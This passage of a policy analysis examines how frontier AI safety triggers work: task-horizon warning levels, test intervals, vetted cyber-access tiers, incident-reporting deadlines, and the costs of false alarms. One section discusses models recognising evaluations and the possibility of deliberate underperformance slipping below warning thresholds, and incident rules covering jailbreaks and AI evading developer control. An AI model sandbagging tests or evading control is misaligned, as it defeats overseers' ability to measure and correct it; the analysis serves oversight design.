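The formula is built for the worst case. In that case, a model has a true horizon of 6.7 hours but scores just under 4.5, so it doesn't set off the warning. Three months later, its successor has a true horizon of 11.3 hours and scores 7.5, which sets off the warning. The developer finishes the safeguards two months after that, just as the true horizon reaches 16 hours.

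If the tests are accurate, the developer's models spend about 7.3 months in the band. Testing and installation take five of those months, and horizons grow by a factor of 1.5 in the other 2.3. If growth slows to a doubling time of seven months, the warning level rises to 6.5 hours, which narrows the band. But models spend 9.1 months in it, because an error of a factor of 1.5 now equals 4.1 months of progress.

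The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Warning level (4-month doubling) | Time in band | Warning level (7-month doubling) | Time in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 hours | 7.3 months | 6.5 hours | 9.1 months |
| Test every month | 6.3 hours | 5.3 months | 7.9 hours | 7.1 months |
| Install safeguards in one month | 5.3 hours | 6.3 months | 7.2 hours | 8.1 months |
| Cut the error factor to 1.25 | 5.4 hours | 6.3 months | 7.8 hours | 7.3 months |
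| Test every six months | 2.7 hours | 10.3 months | 4.8 hours | 12.1 months |

Testing more often is the cheapest way to shrink the band. Cutting a month from the test interval shrinks it by the same amount as cutting a month from installation, and repeating a test is much easier than rebuilding a company's security in half the time. At the prices in AISI's latest cyber tests, 59 long attempts cost about $14,000 in computing, so eight extra rounds a year would cost roughly $110,000 plus staff time. Better tests shrink the band more when progress is slow, but they take research, and nobody can be sure of the true error factor.

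### Growth between tests

The example assumes steady growth, but recent growth has not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks over the company's previous best model. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

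Suppose the doubling time in the example fell from four months to two just after a test. The model with a true horizon of 6.7 hours would have a 16-hour successor in two and a half months, before the next test. The developer might not notice that growth had sped up. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic admitted that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until afterwards. Basing the warning level on the fastest growth the developer considers plausible would be safer, though it would widen the band.

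Another option is to schedule tests by what goes into a model as well as by the calendar. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach, which allows safety buffers in either months or effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). The paper assumes that capabilities won't jump sharply when compute and research effort grow gradually. It doesn't assume that they won't jump sharply within a short time, because AI may speed up research.

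Early frameworks used both kinds of interval.

| Framework | Test again after effective compute grows by | Test again after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times | No fixed period |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 (an aim) | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of fine-tuning and similar improvements |

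Anthropic's first policy also aimed for a buffer of six times effective compute, larger than the fourfold test interval, so that training could continue safely while the tests ran. This left a factor of 1.5 for everything other than the interval itself. Lengthening the time between tests from three months to six, as Anthropic later did, would lower the warning level in the worked example from 4.5 hours to 2.7.

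Later commitments are often tied to events. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, applies to planned releases and large jumps in capability and sets no fixed interval in months. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's count that 9 of 12 companies' policies specified how often to run evaluations. Anthropic has also begun testing before internal use. According to the wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview*, the company kept the first usable version of that model away from its internal agent tools for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen quick assessments. A day is too short for a trial with human volunteers.

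### Time to install safeguards

Safeguards would probably take longer than two months. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programme, which pays people to report such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October, nearly three months ahead of its target but seven and a half months after setting it. If safeguards took seven and a half months in the example, the warning level would have to be 1.7 hours and models would spend almost 13 months in the band.

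The comparison is imperfect, because this was a research project to test safeguards better, and some safeguards need only engineering. But engineering can be slow too. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, and moved more than 100 additional employees to this work. It needed the extra time even after an earlier transfer of dozens of staff. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

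A developer can avoid most of this delay by building the safeguards before any warning. In the example, that would narrow the band by two months, but the developer would have paid for safeguards it might not need for years.

### Early-warning tests and limit evaluations

An early-warning test looks for an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one. A model that can't find a known flaw in a simple program, for example, is unlikely to break into a bank's computers unaided. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds to flag models that might reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. Its framework allows the company to test more often or move the alert threshold if progress outruns the safety buffer (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

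METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* is a template for developers whose models are behind the leaders. These developers begin with cheap preliminary tests, and the template has "pre-hazard" thresholds as well as thresholds for hazardous capabilities. This seems a sensible way to spend a small budget, since a developer would learn little from running expensive tests on a model that fails the cheap ones.

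The approach depends on the gap between the easier ability and the dangerous one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes two ways it can fail. The gap may be smaller than expected, so that the dangerous ability appears before the next scheduled test, or the dangerous ability may appear without the expected warning sign. More frequent testing helps if the gap is small but not if developers are watching for the wrong sign, which is one reason to test the dangerous ability as directly as possible.

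Karnofsky proposed limit evaluations for this purpose. In principle, a developer could run one of these tests and use the result within about a year. For biological weapons, the test might be a laboratory trial in which amateurs attempt a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon.

Limit evaluations are too slow to run every month, but developers can use them to design quicker tests. A team identifies a skill that a model must have to pass the limit evaluation and tests for that skill alone. If the model clearly fails, it would probably fail the limit evaluation too. Passing the quicker test does not show that the model would pass the limit evaluation, because it may still lack other skills it needs.

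A model that passes the limit evaluation might still be unable to cause real harm, since a controlled test is easier than the outside world, but the developer has no harder test left to run. Karnofsky argues in his Carnegie Endowment paper that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability and act accordingly, even if the safeguards are costly.

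A slow test also uses up part of the band. If a limit evaluation takes three months and horizons double every four months, horizons will have grown by a factor of about 1.7 by the time the results arrive. The developer should therefore start installing safeguards when the cheap test triggers a warning rather than wait for the limit evaluation to confirm it.

### How far tests understate ability

The factor of 1.5 in the example is a guess, and some evidence suggests it is too low. Increasing the token budget tenfold improved results on AISI's simulated attacks by up to 59 per cent. Those results measure steps completed in an attack rather than hours of task horizon, so the figure does not carry over directly. If the scales were comparable, though, testing with a small token budget could underestimate capability by enough to use up the entire allowance.

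Weak elicitation could add to the error, since attackers may try harder than evaluators to draw out a model's capabilities. Anthropic admitted to this lapse in 2024. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, concludes that benchmarks often fail to establish the upper limit of what a model can do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls for a substantial safety margin until the science of evaluation improves.

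A saturated test, on which models already score near the maximum, is worse than a merely inaccurate one because no fixed factor can correct its scores. If two models both score 100 per cent, the developer cannot tell whether the newer one is slightly better or ten times better. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the problems in the hacking benchmark Cybench when given 30 attempts at each. According to the system card, quoted in the LessWrong post *Smokey, This Is Not 'Nam*, the model had saturated all of the company's current cyber evaluations. Anthropic's other internal testing found abilities those evaluations did not capture, including signs of some that the company had expected to appear only later.

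Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Overview*, a summary of Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model privately considered this possibility in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audits. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also describes the rate for Mythos 5 as significant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes and that models may have stronger covert capabilities.

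These findings do not show that the models scored lower on purpose. Behavioural audits examine how a model acts, not the most it can do, and a model that suspects a test may still try its best. But if a model with a 16-hour horizon deliberately performed like one with a 2-hour horizon, it would stay below the 4.5-hour warning level. A level low enough to catch it would also cover almost every model the developer makes. It is better to test for deliberate underperformance directly, as Anthropic did during the 24-hour check on Mythos Preview.

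### When tests cannot clear a model

Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a developer treats a model as over the threshold unless tests show that it is below. Anthropic and OpenAI have both classified models this way since 2025. The rule gives developers a reason to improve their tests, because they have to add safeguards whenever the tests fail to rule out the capability. If they had to add safeguards only after tests proved the capability, weak tests would save them money.

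In the worked example, a model that scores 10.7 hours could have a true horizon of 16 hours, because the test may understate the horizon by a factor of 1.5. The developer would so need full safeguards at a score of 10.7, about 2.3 months earlier than if it waited for a score of 16. The warning level stays at 4.5 hours because the formula already allows for this error.

If the tests become less reliable and the error factor rises to 3, the developer can no longer clear a model that scores above 5.3 hours, and the warning level falls to 2.2 hours. Models would then spend 11.3 months between the warning level and a true horizon of 16 hours, up from 7.3, even though they are no more dangerous. If the tests become saturated, the developer can't use them to clear any new model, and the rule covers every model until someone builds a harder test.

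Uncertainty can affect a developer's conclusions even without a formal rule. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cyber evaluations.

The margin between a measurement and a threshold can be small. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, and the company's August 2026 report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report. An underestimate of 2 per cent would have been enough to hide a crossing. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

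Anthropic's policy deals with this partly by counting the threshold as met if the company observes or expects a doubling. In November, the company determined that the threshold was met based on expected progress. Counting expected doublings lets it act before slow indicators show one, but outsiders have to trust forecasts that Anthropic has largely kept private.

### Lifting the duties

If a developer imposes safeguards at one score and lifts them just below it, small test errors can switch the safeguards on and off. Suppose three equally capable models in a row score 16.5, 15.5 and 16.5 hours. With a single threshold of 16, the developer would install the safeguards, remove them and then need another two months to put them back. If someone stole the model weights before the safeguards were back, restoring them would not undo the theft.

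Setting the level for lifting duties below the level that triggers them prevents this. In the example, a developer that removes the safeguards may have to wait three months for the next test and then spend two months reinstalling them. To stay safe for those five months, it should remove them only if its newest model scores below 4.5 hours, which is also the warning level. A smaller gap might be enough for a single finished model, which improves only through better tools and prompts. The developer could also require two low scores in a row, so that one unusually low score would not end the duties.

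The gap shouldn't be so large that safeguards become permanent by default, because some are expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The EU AI Act allows providers to ask for a designation to be lifted, but the Commission uses the same criteria to remove it as to impose it. Providers must wait six months before asking, which prevents rapid reversals but doesn't require stronger evidence. OpenAI's framework explicitly allows safeguards to be relaxed, but this depends on what competitors release rather than on a lower test score.

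Because California's revenue test has a single level, it could switch a developer's duties on and off. A frontier developer with revenue of $510 million in 2026, $490 million in 2027 and $510 million in 2028 would be a large frontier developer in 2027 and 2029 but not in 2028. It would have to publish a safety framework in only two of those three years, even if its models were equally dangerous throughout. The state could avoid this by keeping a company in the higher tier until its revenue had stayed below $400 million for two years.

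## Access tiers and incident triggers after release

A developer whose model crosses a threshold can shelve it, keep it for its own staff, offer it to vetted customers, sell access to the public with or without filters on dangerous requests, or publish the weights. A rule can tighten access by limiting it to fewer users and relax it by allowing more. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can't tighten access again because it cannot get the copies back.

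### How much access changes the risk

Anterola and colleagues quantify these choices with a release factor, an exposure multiplier set at 1 for public access. The factor varies by attacker because a small-time fraudster is more likely to fail an identity check than a foreign intelligence service. The table shows their values for three of the five attacker classes, and the total added harm for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

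| Who gets access | Low-skill fraudsters | Criminals who break into large companies | State-level attackers | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, including the weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| The public | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's staff | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

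To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut exposure to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5 per cent of public access. For a limit of $500 million, the target is 0.74 per cent. Uncertainty about the total cost of cybercrime by itself means the first target could be anywhere from 0.7 to 7 per cent.

On these numbers, vetted access passes, with about 0.5 per cent of public exposure, and filters alone fail badly. But the multipliers are the researchers' own guesses, and the passing result is fragile. If the multiplier for criminals who break into large companies were 5 per cent instead of 0.9 per cent, the total would exceed $1 billion.

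The method is also too strict. Even if a model never completed AISI's simulated attack, its developer would have to cut exposure to 2 per cent, so the rule would require vetting for models already in general use. Leaving out defenders' use of AI makes narrow access look better than it is. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the harm from phishing and other low-skill attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion and the target would rise to 3.3 per cent. The ranking of the options is more useful than the dollar figures.

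To check a developer's claim about its vetting, an auditor could break the multiplier into parts:

exposure = access × capability retained × throughput × detection failure + leakage

Exposure is the product of four terms, plus leakage. The four terms are access, which is the share of attackers who get in, how much of the model's capability they can use, how heavily they can use it, and how often monitoring misses them. Leakage covers other routes, such as stolen weights. Suppose one attacker in ten gets an account. Those who do have the model's full capability, can make half as many requests as a public user and escape detection 20 per cent of the time. With leakage of 0.2 per cent, exposure is 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.002, or 1.2 per cent, which meets the target. If monitoring misses 30 per cent of attackers, exposure rises to 1.7 per cent, which exceeds the target.

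The auditor would need to know how often identity checks accept impostors, how often users evade monitoring, and how often they jailbreak the model (get it to answer requests it should refuse). The auditor would also need evidence on hijacked accounts, purchases through front companies and the security of the weights. Some of this is easy to measure. If testers submitted 199 false applications and the developer rejected them all, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of such applications succeed. Making the applications as convincing as a well-funded attacker's would be harder. Anterola and colleagues add that no existing body can compel audits of this kind against a standard shared by all companies.

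### Vetted access to cyber models

According to OpenAI, its vetting programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and added higher tiers in April, the top one with a more permissive model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic was more restrictive and gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Both approaches count as vetted access, but their multipliers would presumably be quite different.

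Both companies now have several tiers. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, and on OpenAI's help page for its Daybreak programme, as of late November.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Review target of two days |
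| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that do offensive testing | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 users; review target of two weeks, currently taking longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | Tests of those systems, research on the most severe techniques | 25 users; review with the US government, no target time |
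| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work | Standard refusals on the newest models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, access to specialised cyber models | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

A security firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. Without either, the firm must have been registered for at least a year, employ two or more certified testers, and show a recent contract, test report or client reference. Anthropic bans some uses at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

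OpenAI's restrictions depend on the model as well as the user. An individual with Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but the standard refusals on GPT-6.2 Sol, and individuals cannot apply for Red. Tighter access to stronger models makes sense, but unless OpenAI moves each model down a tier in time, independent researchers will keep working with older models than the criminals they study may have.

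Several of the conditions correspond to terms in the exposure formula. Identity checks keep attackers out, caps on users limit throughput, and Anthropic's data-retention rules help it detect misuse. But vetting also gives approved users more of the model's capability, so a hijacked vetted account is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one. This is a good reason for Anthropic to require customers to replace their access keys at least every seven days. The programme pages describe such controls in detail, but an auditor would need to know how often they fail.

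### What restrictions cost legitimate users

Filters block nearly all of the most sensitive requests from ordinary users. In a test reported in it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent of requests for help with tasks like bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a system. The Daybreak Blue version answered about 2 per cent, and the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3 per cent.

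For these tasks, Blue is barely better than no approval. That may be deliberate, because OpenAI designed Blue for defensive work such as code review and incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. But defenders sometimes have to exploit a flaw to find out whether it matters. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

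The share of requests answered and the exposure target are both 1.5 per cent, but they refer to different things. An attacker can rephrase a refused request or split it into harmless-looking pieces. Most of the harm in the estimate also comes from phishing and fraud, which require no help with breaking into a system.

Delay is the other main drawback. Red Team Access covers a firm's own systems, so a firm that tests clients' systems needs a second approval, which takes about a week. If the two reviews run in sequence and both meet their targets, the firm waits three weeks, long enough to miss a short contract. It must also have background checks, company-controlled devices and stronger logins in place, which are a greater burden for a firm of five people than for a bank. Neither programme currently lets a company build a product in which its own customers can prompt the less restricted model,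 though OpenAI refers such companies to a separate partner programme.

Approved users can still be refused. Anthropic warns that its filters block some permitted work, and OpenAI warns that some safeguards remain even with Red. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the checks banks run on customers, where unusual activity attracts scrutiny. False alarms are hard to avoid with such checks because a penetration tester's job is to behave like an attacker, so honest testers stand out for the same reasons as criminals.

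Keeping a model inside the company disadvantages outsiders the most, since defenders elsewhere can't use it. Open weights let researchers use a model without applying for access and waiting, but they also give attackers the same immediate access.

### Triggers that fire on events

Tests can miss a danger and vetting can fail, so some rules impose duties when an incident occurs after release, such as a theft of model weights or a death. Incident triggers do not depend on forecasts of what a model can do, but the harm may already be done by the time they apply.

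A jailbreak could reasonably lead a developer to narrow access. On the figures above, a jailbreak that completely disabled a public model's filters would raise the added harm from $39.3 billion to $67.9 billion a year. Most jailbreaks are less serious. Developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how serious one is, so Anthropic has proposed a framework for grading them. Until they agree on one, a rule that restricts access after a "serious" jailbreak leaves the developer to decide which jailbreaks are serious.

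The law mostly requires developers to report incidents rather than restrict the model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. California and New York use a single category, the critical safety incident, though California requires faster reporting in emergencies.

| Rule | Event | First report due |
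|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
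| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Providers have more time to report a death than a disrupted power grid, presumably because the authorities can still limit the damage from the grid failure.

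California's critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovers a theft but knows of no resulting death or injury would have five days to report it under the EU Code, but no duty to report it as a critical safety incident in California. This is a serious gap because a warning would help most in the days after a theft.

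### From national to international handling

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, make the same criticism of rules that wait for confirmed harm. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can see the theft but not what the thieves do with the weights. Authorities may see the later attacks without knowing where the tools came from.

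The proposal sorts incidents into three outcomes. Escalation mobilises an international response, an alert shares information or offers support, and the remaining incidents need no international action. The 27 candidate criteria came from AI regulation, incident databases, and fields such as public health, nuclear safety and finance. A criterion was kept only if it mattered to the decision, had a precedent, and could be judged with the information people would realistically have. The attacker's intent was excluded because responders rarely know it at first, and because international health rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

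Eight criteria remained. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, explain the order in which to apply them:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is it within scope? Some jurisdictions may exclude military uses.
3. Does it meet an immediate trigger? These include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a dangerous model's weights, and an AI system evading its developer's control.
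4. Does it belong to a pattern of incidents with a common cause?
5. How severe is the harm on a five-level scale?
6. Could it spread across borders, so that containing it needs other countries' help?
7. Has it done irreversible harm with consequences beyond the country where it happened?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other developers or countries share?

An immediate trigger leads to escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. Without one, harm leads to escalation by itself if it is severe enough, and a level-4 incident is severe enough in any sector. For less severe incidents, the answers to questions six and seven can still lead to escalation. A near miss leads to an alert.

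Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. One of the three was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, which they set aside because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The order of the questions seems wrong for such a case. The immediate triggers are meant to work early, but investigators may need weeks to recover a suspect's conversations with a chatbot. An alert based on reasonable suspicion would have few drawbacks.

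Some harms have no single event to report. OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk signs for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. For harms like these, Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance and reporting spikes above the usual level or sustained increases. The usual levels are hard to establish because developers hold most of the data and have the least incentive to report it.

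Suppose criminals hijack a security firm's vetted account and use the model to shut down booking systems at 30 freight companies in Spain and Portugal. The outage lasts two days and costs €40 million, but nobody is hurt. The developer can tell from its logs that the model wrote the attack code, and the targets are civilian. The criminals have not taken the weights, so no immediate trigger applies.

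Two attacks in the previous month also began with hijacked vetted accounts, so the assessors treat all three as one incident. They rate the combined harm at level 3, which is not enough on its own for escalation. But the incident escalates at the sixth question because the criminals still control accounts in other countries, and the authorities there will have to help shut them down. If the developer had already closed every hijacked account and the companies had recovered their data, the assessors would probably issue only an alert, so that other developers could check their own vetting programmes.

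Under the EU Code, the developer would probably have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. In California, it would probably have no critical safety incident to report, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. If the criminals had also copied the weights, the incident would escalate at the third question, but California's reporting duty would still depend on whether someone was later hurt.

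## False alarms, missed alarms and the cost of uncertainty

A false alarm rarely costs the same as a missed alarm, so the best trigger is seldom the one that makes the fewest errors.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Let c be the cost of a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary, and L the loss that a necessary one averts, after subtracting its own cost. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, adding the safeguard gains L with probability p and wastes c with probability 1 − p. It is worth adding when

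p × L > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c ÷ (c + L)

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and, if the model is harmful, would avert a loss of $5 billion net of that cost. The safeguard is worth adding when the probability that the model is harmful exceeds 50 ÷ 5,050, or about 1 per cent, so a developer that is 98 per cent sure the model is harmless should still add it.

If every model that set off the alarm had a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, 99 alarms in 100 would be false. Those 99 would cost $4.95 billion, about as much as one missed alarm. A correctly set trigger can therefore give a false alarm nearly every time it fires, so many false alarms do not show that it is too strict.

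Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm is severe and irreversible. Some regulators lower the acceptable probability more steeply than the formula does as the harm increases. Under the Dutch nuclear rules, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. In the formula, a tenfold increase in L lowers the threshold only about tenfold, from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

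### Splitting the response

Suppose the developer can split the safeguard into two steps. The first costs $5 million and averts half the net loss, and the second costs $45 million and averts the rest. The first step is worth taking when the probability of danger exceeds 5 ÷ 2,505, or 0.2 per cent, and the second when it exceeds 45 ÷ 2,545, or 1.8 per cent. The table shows the expected net benefit in millions of dollars.

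| Probability of danger | First step only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −2.5 | −45.0 |
| 0.5% | 7.5 | −24.8 |
| 1% | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| 1.4% | 30.1 | 20.7 |
| 3% | 70.2 | 101.5 |

The main argument for graduated triggers is that a single trigger requires too little for some models and too much for others. A single trigger at 1 per cent would require nothing for a model with a 0.5 per cent chance of being dangerous, although $5 million of precautions would be worthwhile. It would require the full $50 million for a model with a 1.4 per cent chance, although the first step alone would do better by about $9 million.

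An extra tier helps only if the early step is unusually good value. If each step cost $25 million and averted half the loss, both would be worthwhile at 1 per cent, and the extra tier would achieve nothing. A regulator should therefore start a new tier where further protection becomes markedly more expensive, instead of spacing tiers evenly along the scale.

The first step can also be a test. Suppose a test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. For a model with a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, adding the full safeguards only after a positive result has an expected net benefit of $35 million, before the cost of the test, compared with $0.5 million for adding them without testing. The test is worth having even though more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

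### Estimating the loss and the cost

This assumes that someone can estimate p, L and c. Current tests can hardly distinguish a 0.2 per cent chance of danger from a 1.8 per cent chance, because even ten failed attempts in a row cannot rule out a fairly high success rate.

L is the hardest value to estimate. If it is $500 million, the threshold is 9 per cent, and if it is $50 billion, the threshold is 0.1 per cent. A regulator that thinks the two figures equally likely can use their average, which gives a threshold of 0.2 per cent. If it gives the higher figure only a one-in-ten chance, the threshold rises to 0.9 per cent. The threshold depends mostly on how likely the worst case is, which is what people know least about. For biological weapons, where nobody has a reliable estimate, the formula gives no usable threshold.

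Even industries with better data disagree about how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries. Maritime regulators instead worked out how much benefit to society should outweigh the risk of one death, using aviation revenue as a measure of benefit. That method would suit AI badly, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as basic scientific advances. For the same reason, c is too low if it includes only the developer's own bills and leaves out what users lose.

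L is also smaller when rivals sell equally dangerous models without safeguards. But Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies take rivals' expected models into account when estimating risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

The formula also assumes that the same people bear the costs and the losses. In the example, the damage without the safeguard is $5.05 billion. If the developer would bear only 2 per cent of it, through lawsuits and lost customers, paying $50 million for the safeguard would be worthwhile for the developer only if the chance of danger exceeded about 50 per cent. The threshold for society is still 1 per cent, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the trigger.

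The $50 million in the example is illustrative, and companies have so far reported only parts of the real cost, such as Anthropic's delay to pre-training. OpenAI's new monitoring has a 20 per cent overhead, which would be $200 million a year on a service that costs $1 billion a year to run. Using $200 million for c would raise the threshold from 1 per cent to 3.8 per cent.

These are mostly precautions that the companies chose to take, so they are weak evidence of what legal duties cost. The state laws are also too new to have much of a record. Any future estimate should count only the extra cost. If a developer would have built the safeguards anyway, c is the cost of building them sooner.

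### The case against more tiers

Every extra tier adds a boundary that people can dispute. In the task-horizon example, test error would leave a developer's status in doubt for about 2.3 months with one boundary and about seven months with three.

For a model with a 0.5 per cent chance of being dangerous, the first step has an expected net benefit of $7.5 million before the cost of running the tier. If legal advice, extra tests and management time cost more than that, the developer and the public would be better off without the tier.

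Smaller steps give companies less to gain from disputing each threshold, but two steps still leave most of the original dispute in place and add a smaller one. Under the single trigger, a developer that argues its way below the threshold saves $50 million. With two steps, it saves $45 million at the upper threshold and $5 million at the lower one.

A wide tolerance band also keeps companies under provisional duties for longer, and uncertainty about what comes next can stop harmless work. Suppose a start-up has such a project, worth $20 million, and sees an even chance that officials will impose $50 million of duties on it. The project's expected value is −$5 million, so the start-up drops it, even if officials would have granted an exemption, and nobody records a false alarm because the trigger never fired.

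If the start-up faced a 50% chance of duties costing only $5 million, the expected value would be $17.5 million and the start-up would carry on. A light first tier can therefore reduce the cost of uncertainty, but only if companies do not expect the heavier duties to follow automatically.

More tiers also give officials more discretion, because they have to decide when mixed evidence justifies moving a model into or out of a higher tier. Discretion helps when the measure is poor, but it favours companies that can afford to argue their case.

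### Precise rules and flexible standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules, whose content lawmakers settle before anyone acts, from standards, whose content a court or official settles afterwards. "More than 10²⁶ operations" is a rule, while OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is closer to a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules typically cost more to create and less to interpret and apply. If people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose meaning is settled only after they act.

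The choice then depends partly on how often officials will use the law. Suppose a rule costs $10 million to research and write and $100,000 to apply to each model. A standard costs $1 million to write, but each model needs $1 million of legal advice and official review. The rule is cheaper if it covers more than ten models. If it goes out of date so quickly that the regulator has to rewrite it every year, it must cover more than ten models a year to save money. For a law aimed at the 10 to 20 most advanced models, the choice would be close.

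With a precise rule, the developer knows what it has to do, but the public can't be sure that the rule covers every dangerous model. A flexible standard can cover a model that the rule misses, but the developer may not learn whether its precautions were enough until after the release. If the standard takes costs into account, the regulator also has to rely on the developer's account of what a safeguard costs, which the developer has a reason to exaggerate.

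Kaplow's later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), separates when a law gets its content from how finely it distinguishes between cases. The number of tiers concerns only how fine the distinctions are. A law with ten tiers and published compute limits could leave developers in much less doubt than one with two tiers divided by the word "significant". The complaint that tiers create uncertainty is therefore mostly about vague boundaries.

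In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend that AI regulation start mainly with broad principles, under close oversight, and probably become more rule-based over time. They think regulators still know too little to write detailed requirements, and that specific rules can quickly become outdated or encourage box-ticking. They also assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, and say a more rule-based approach might be better if that assumption is wrong.

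The assumption is reasonable for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, but less so for a start-up whose $7 million training run passes the EU's threshold. A sensible compromise is to use a precise rule for entry to the lowest tier, where many companies need a quick answer, and to rely more on judgement in the higher tiers. The EU AI Act does something like this by combining a numerical threshold with an open-ended duty to reduce systemic risk.

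### Ordinary work that uses as much computing as an attack

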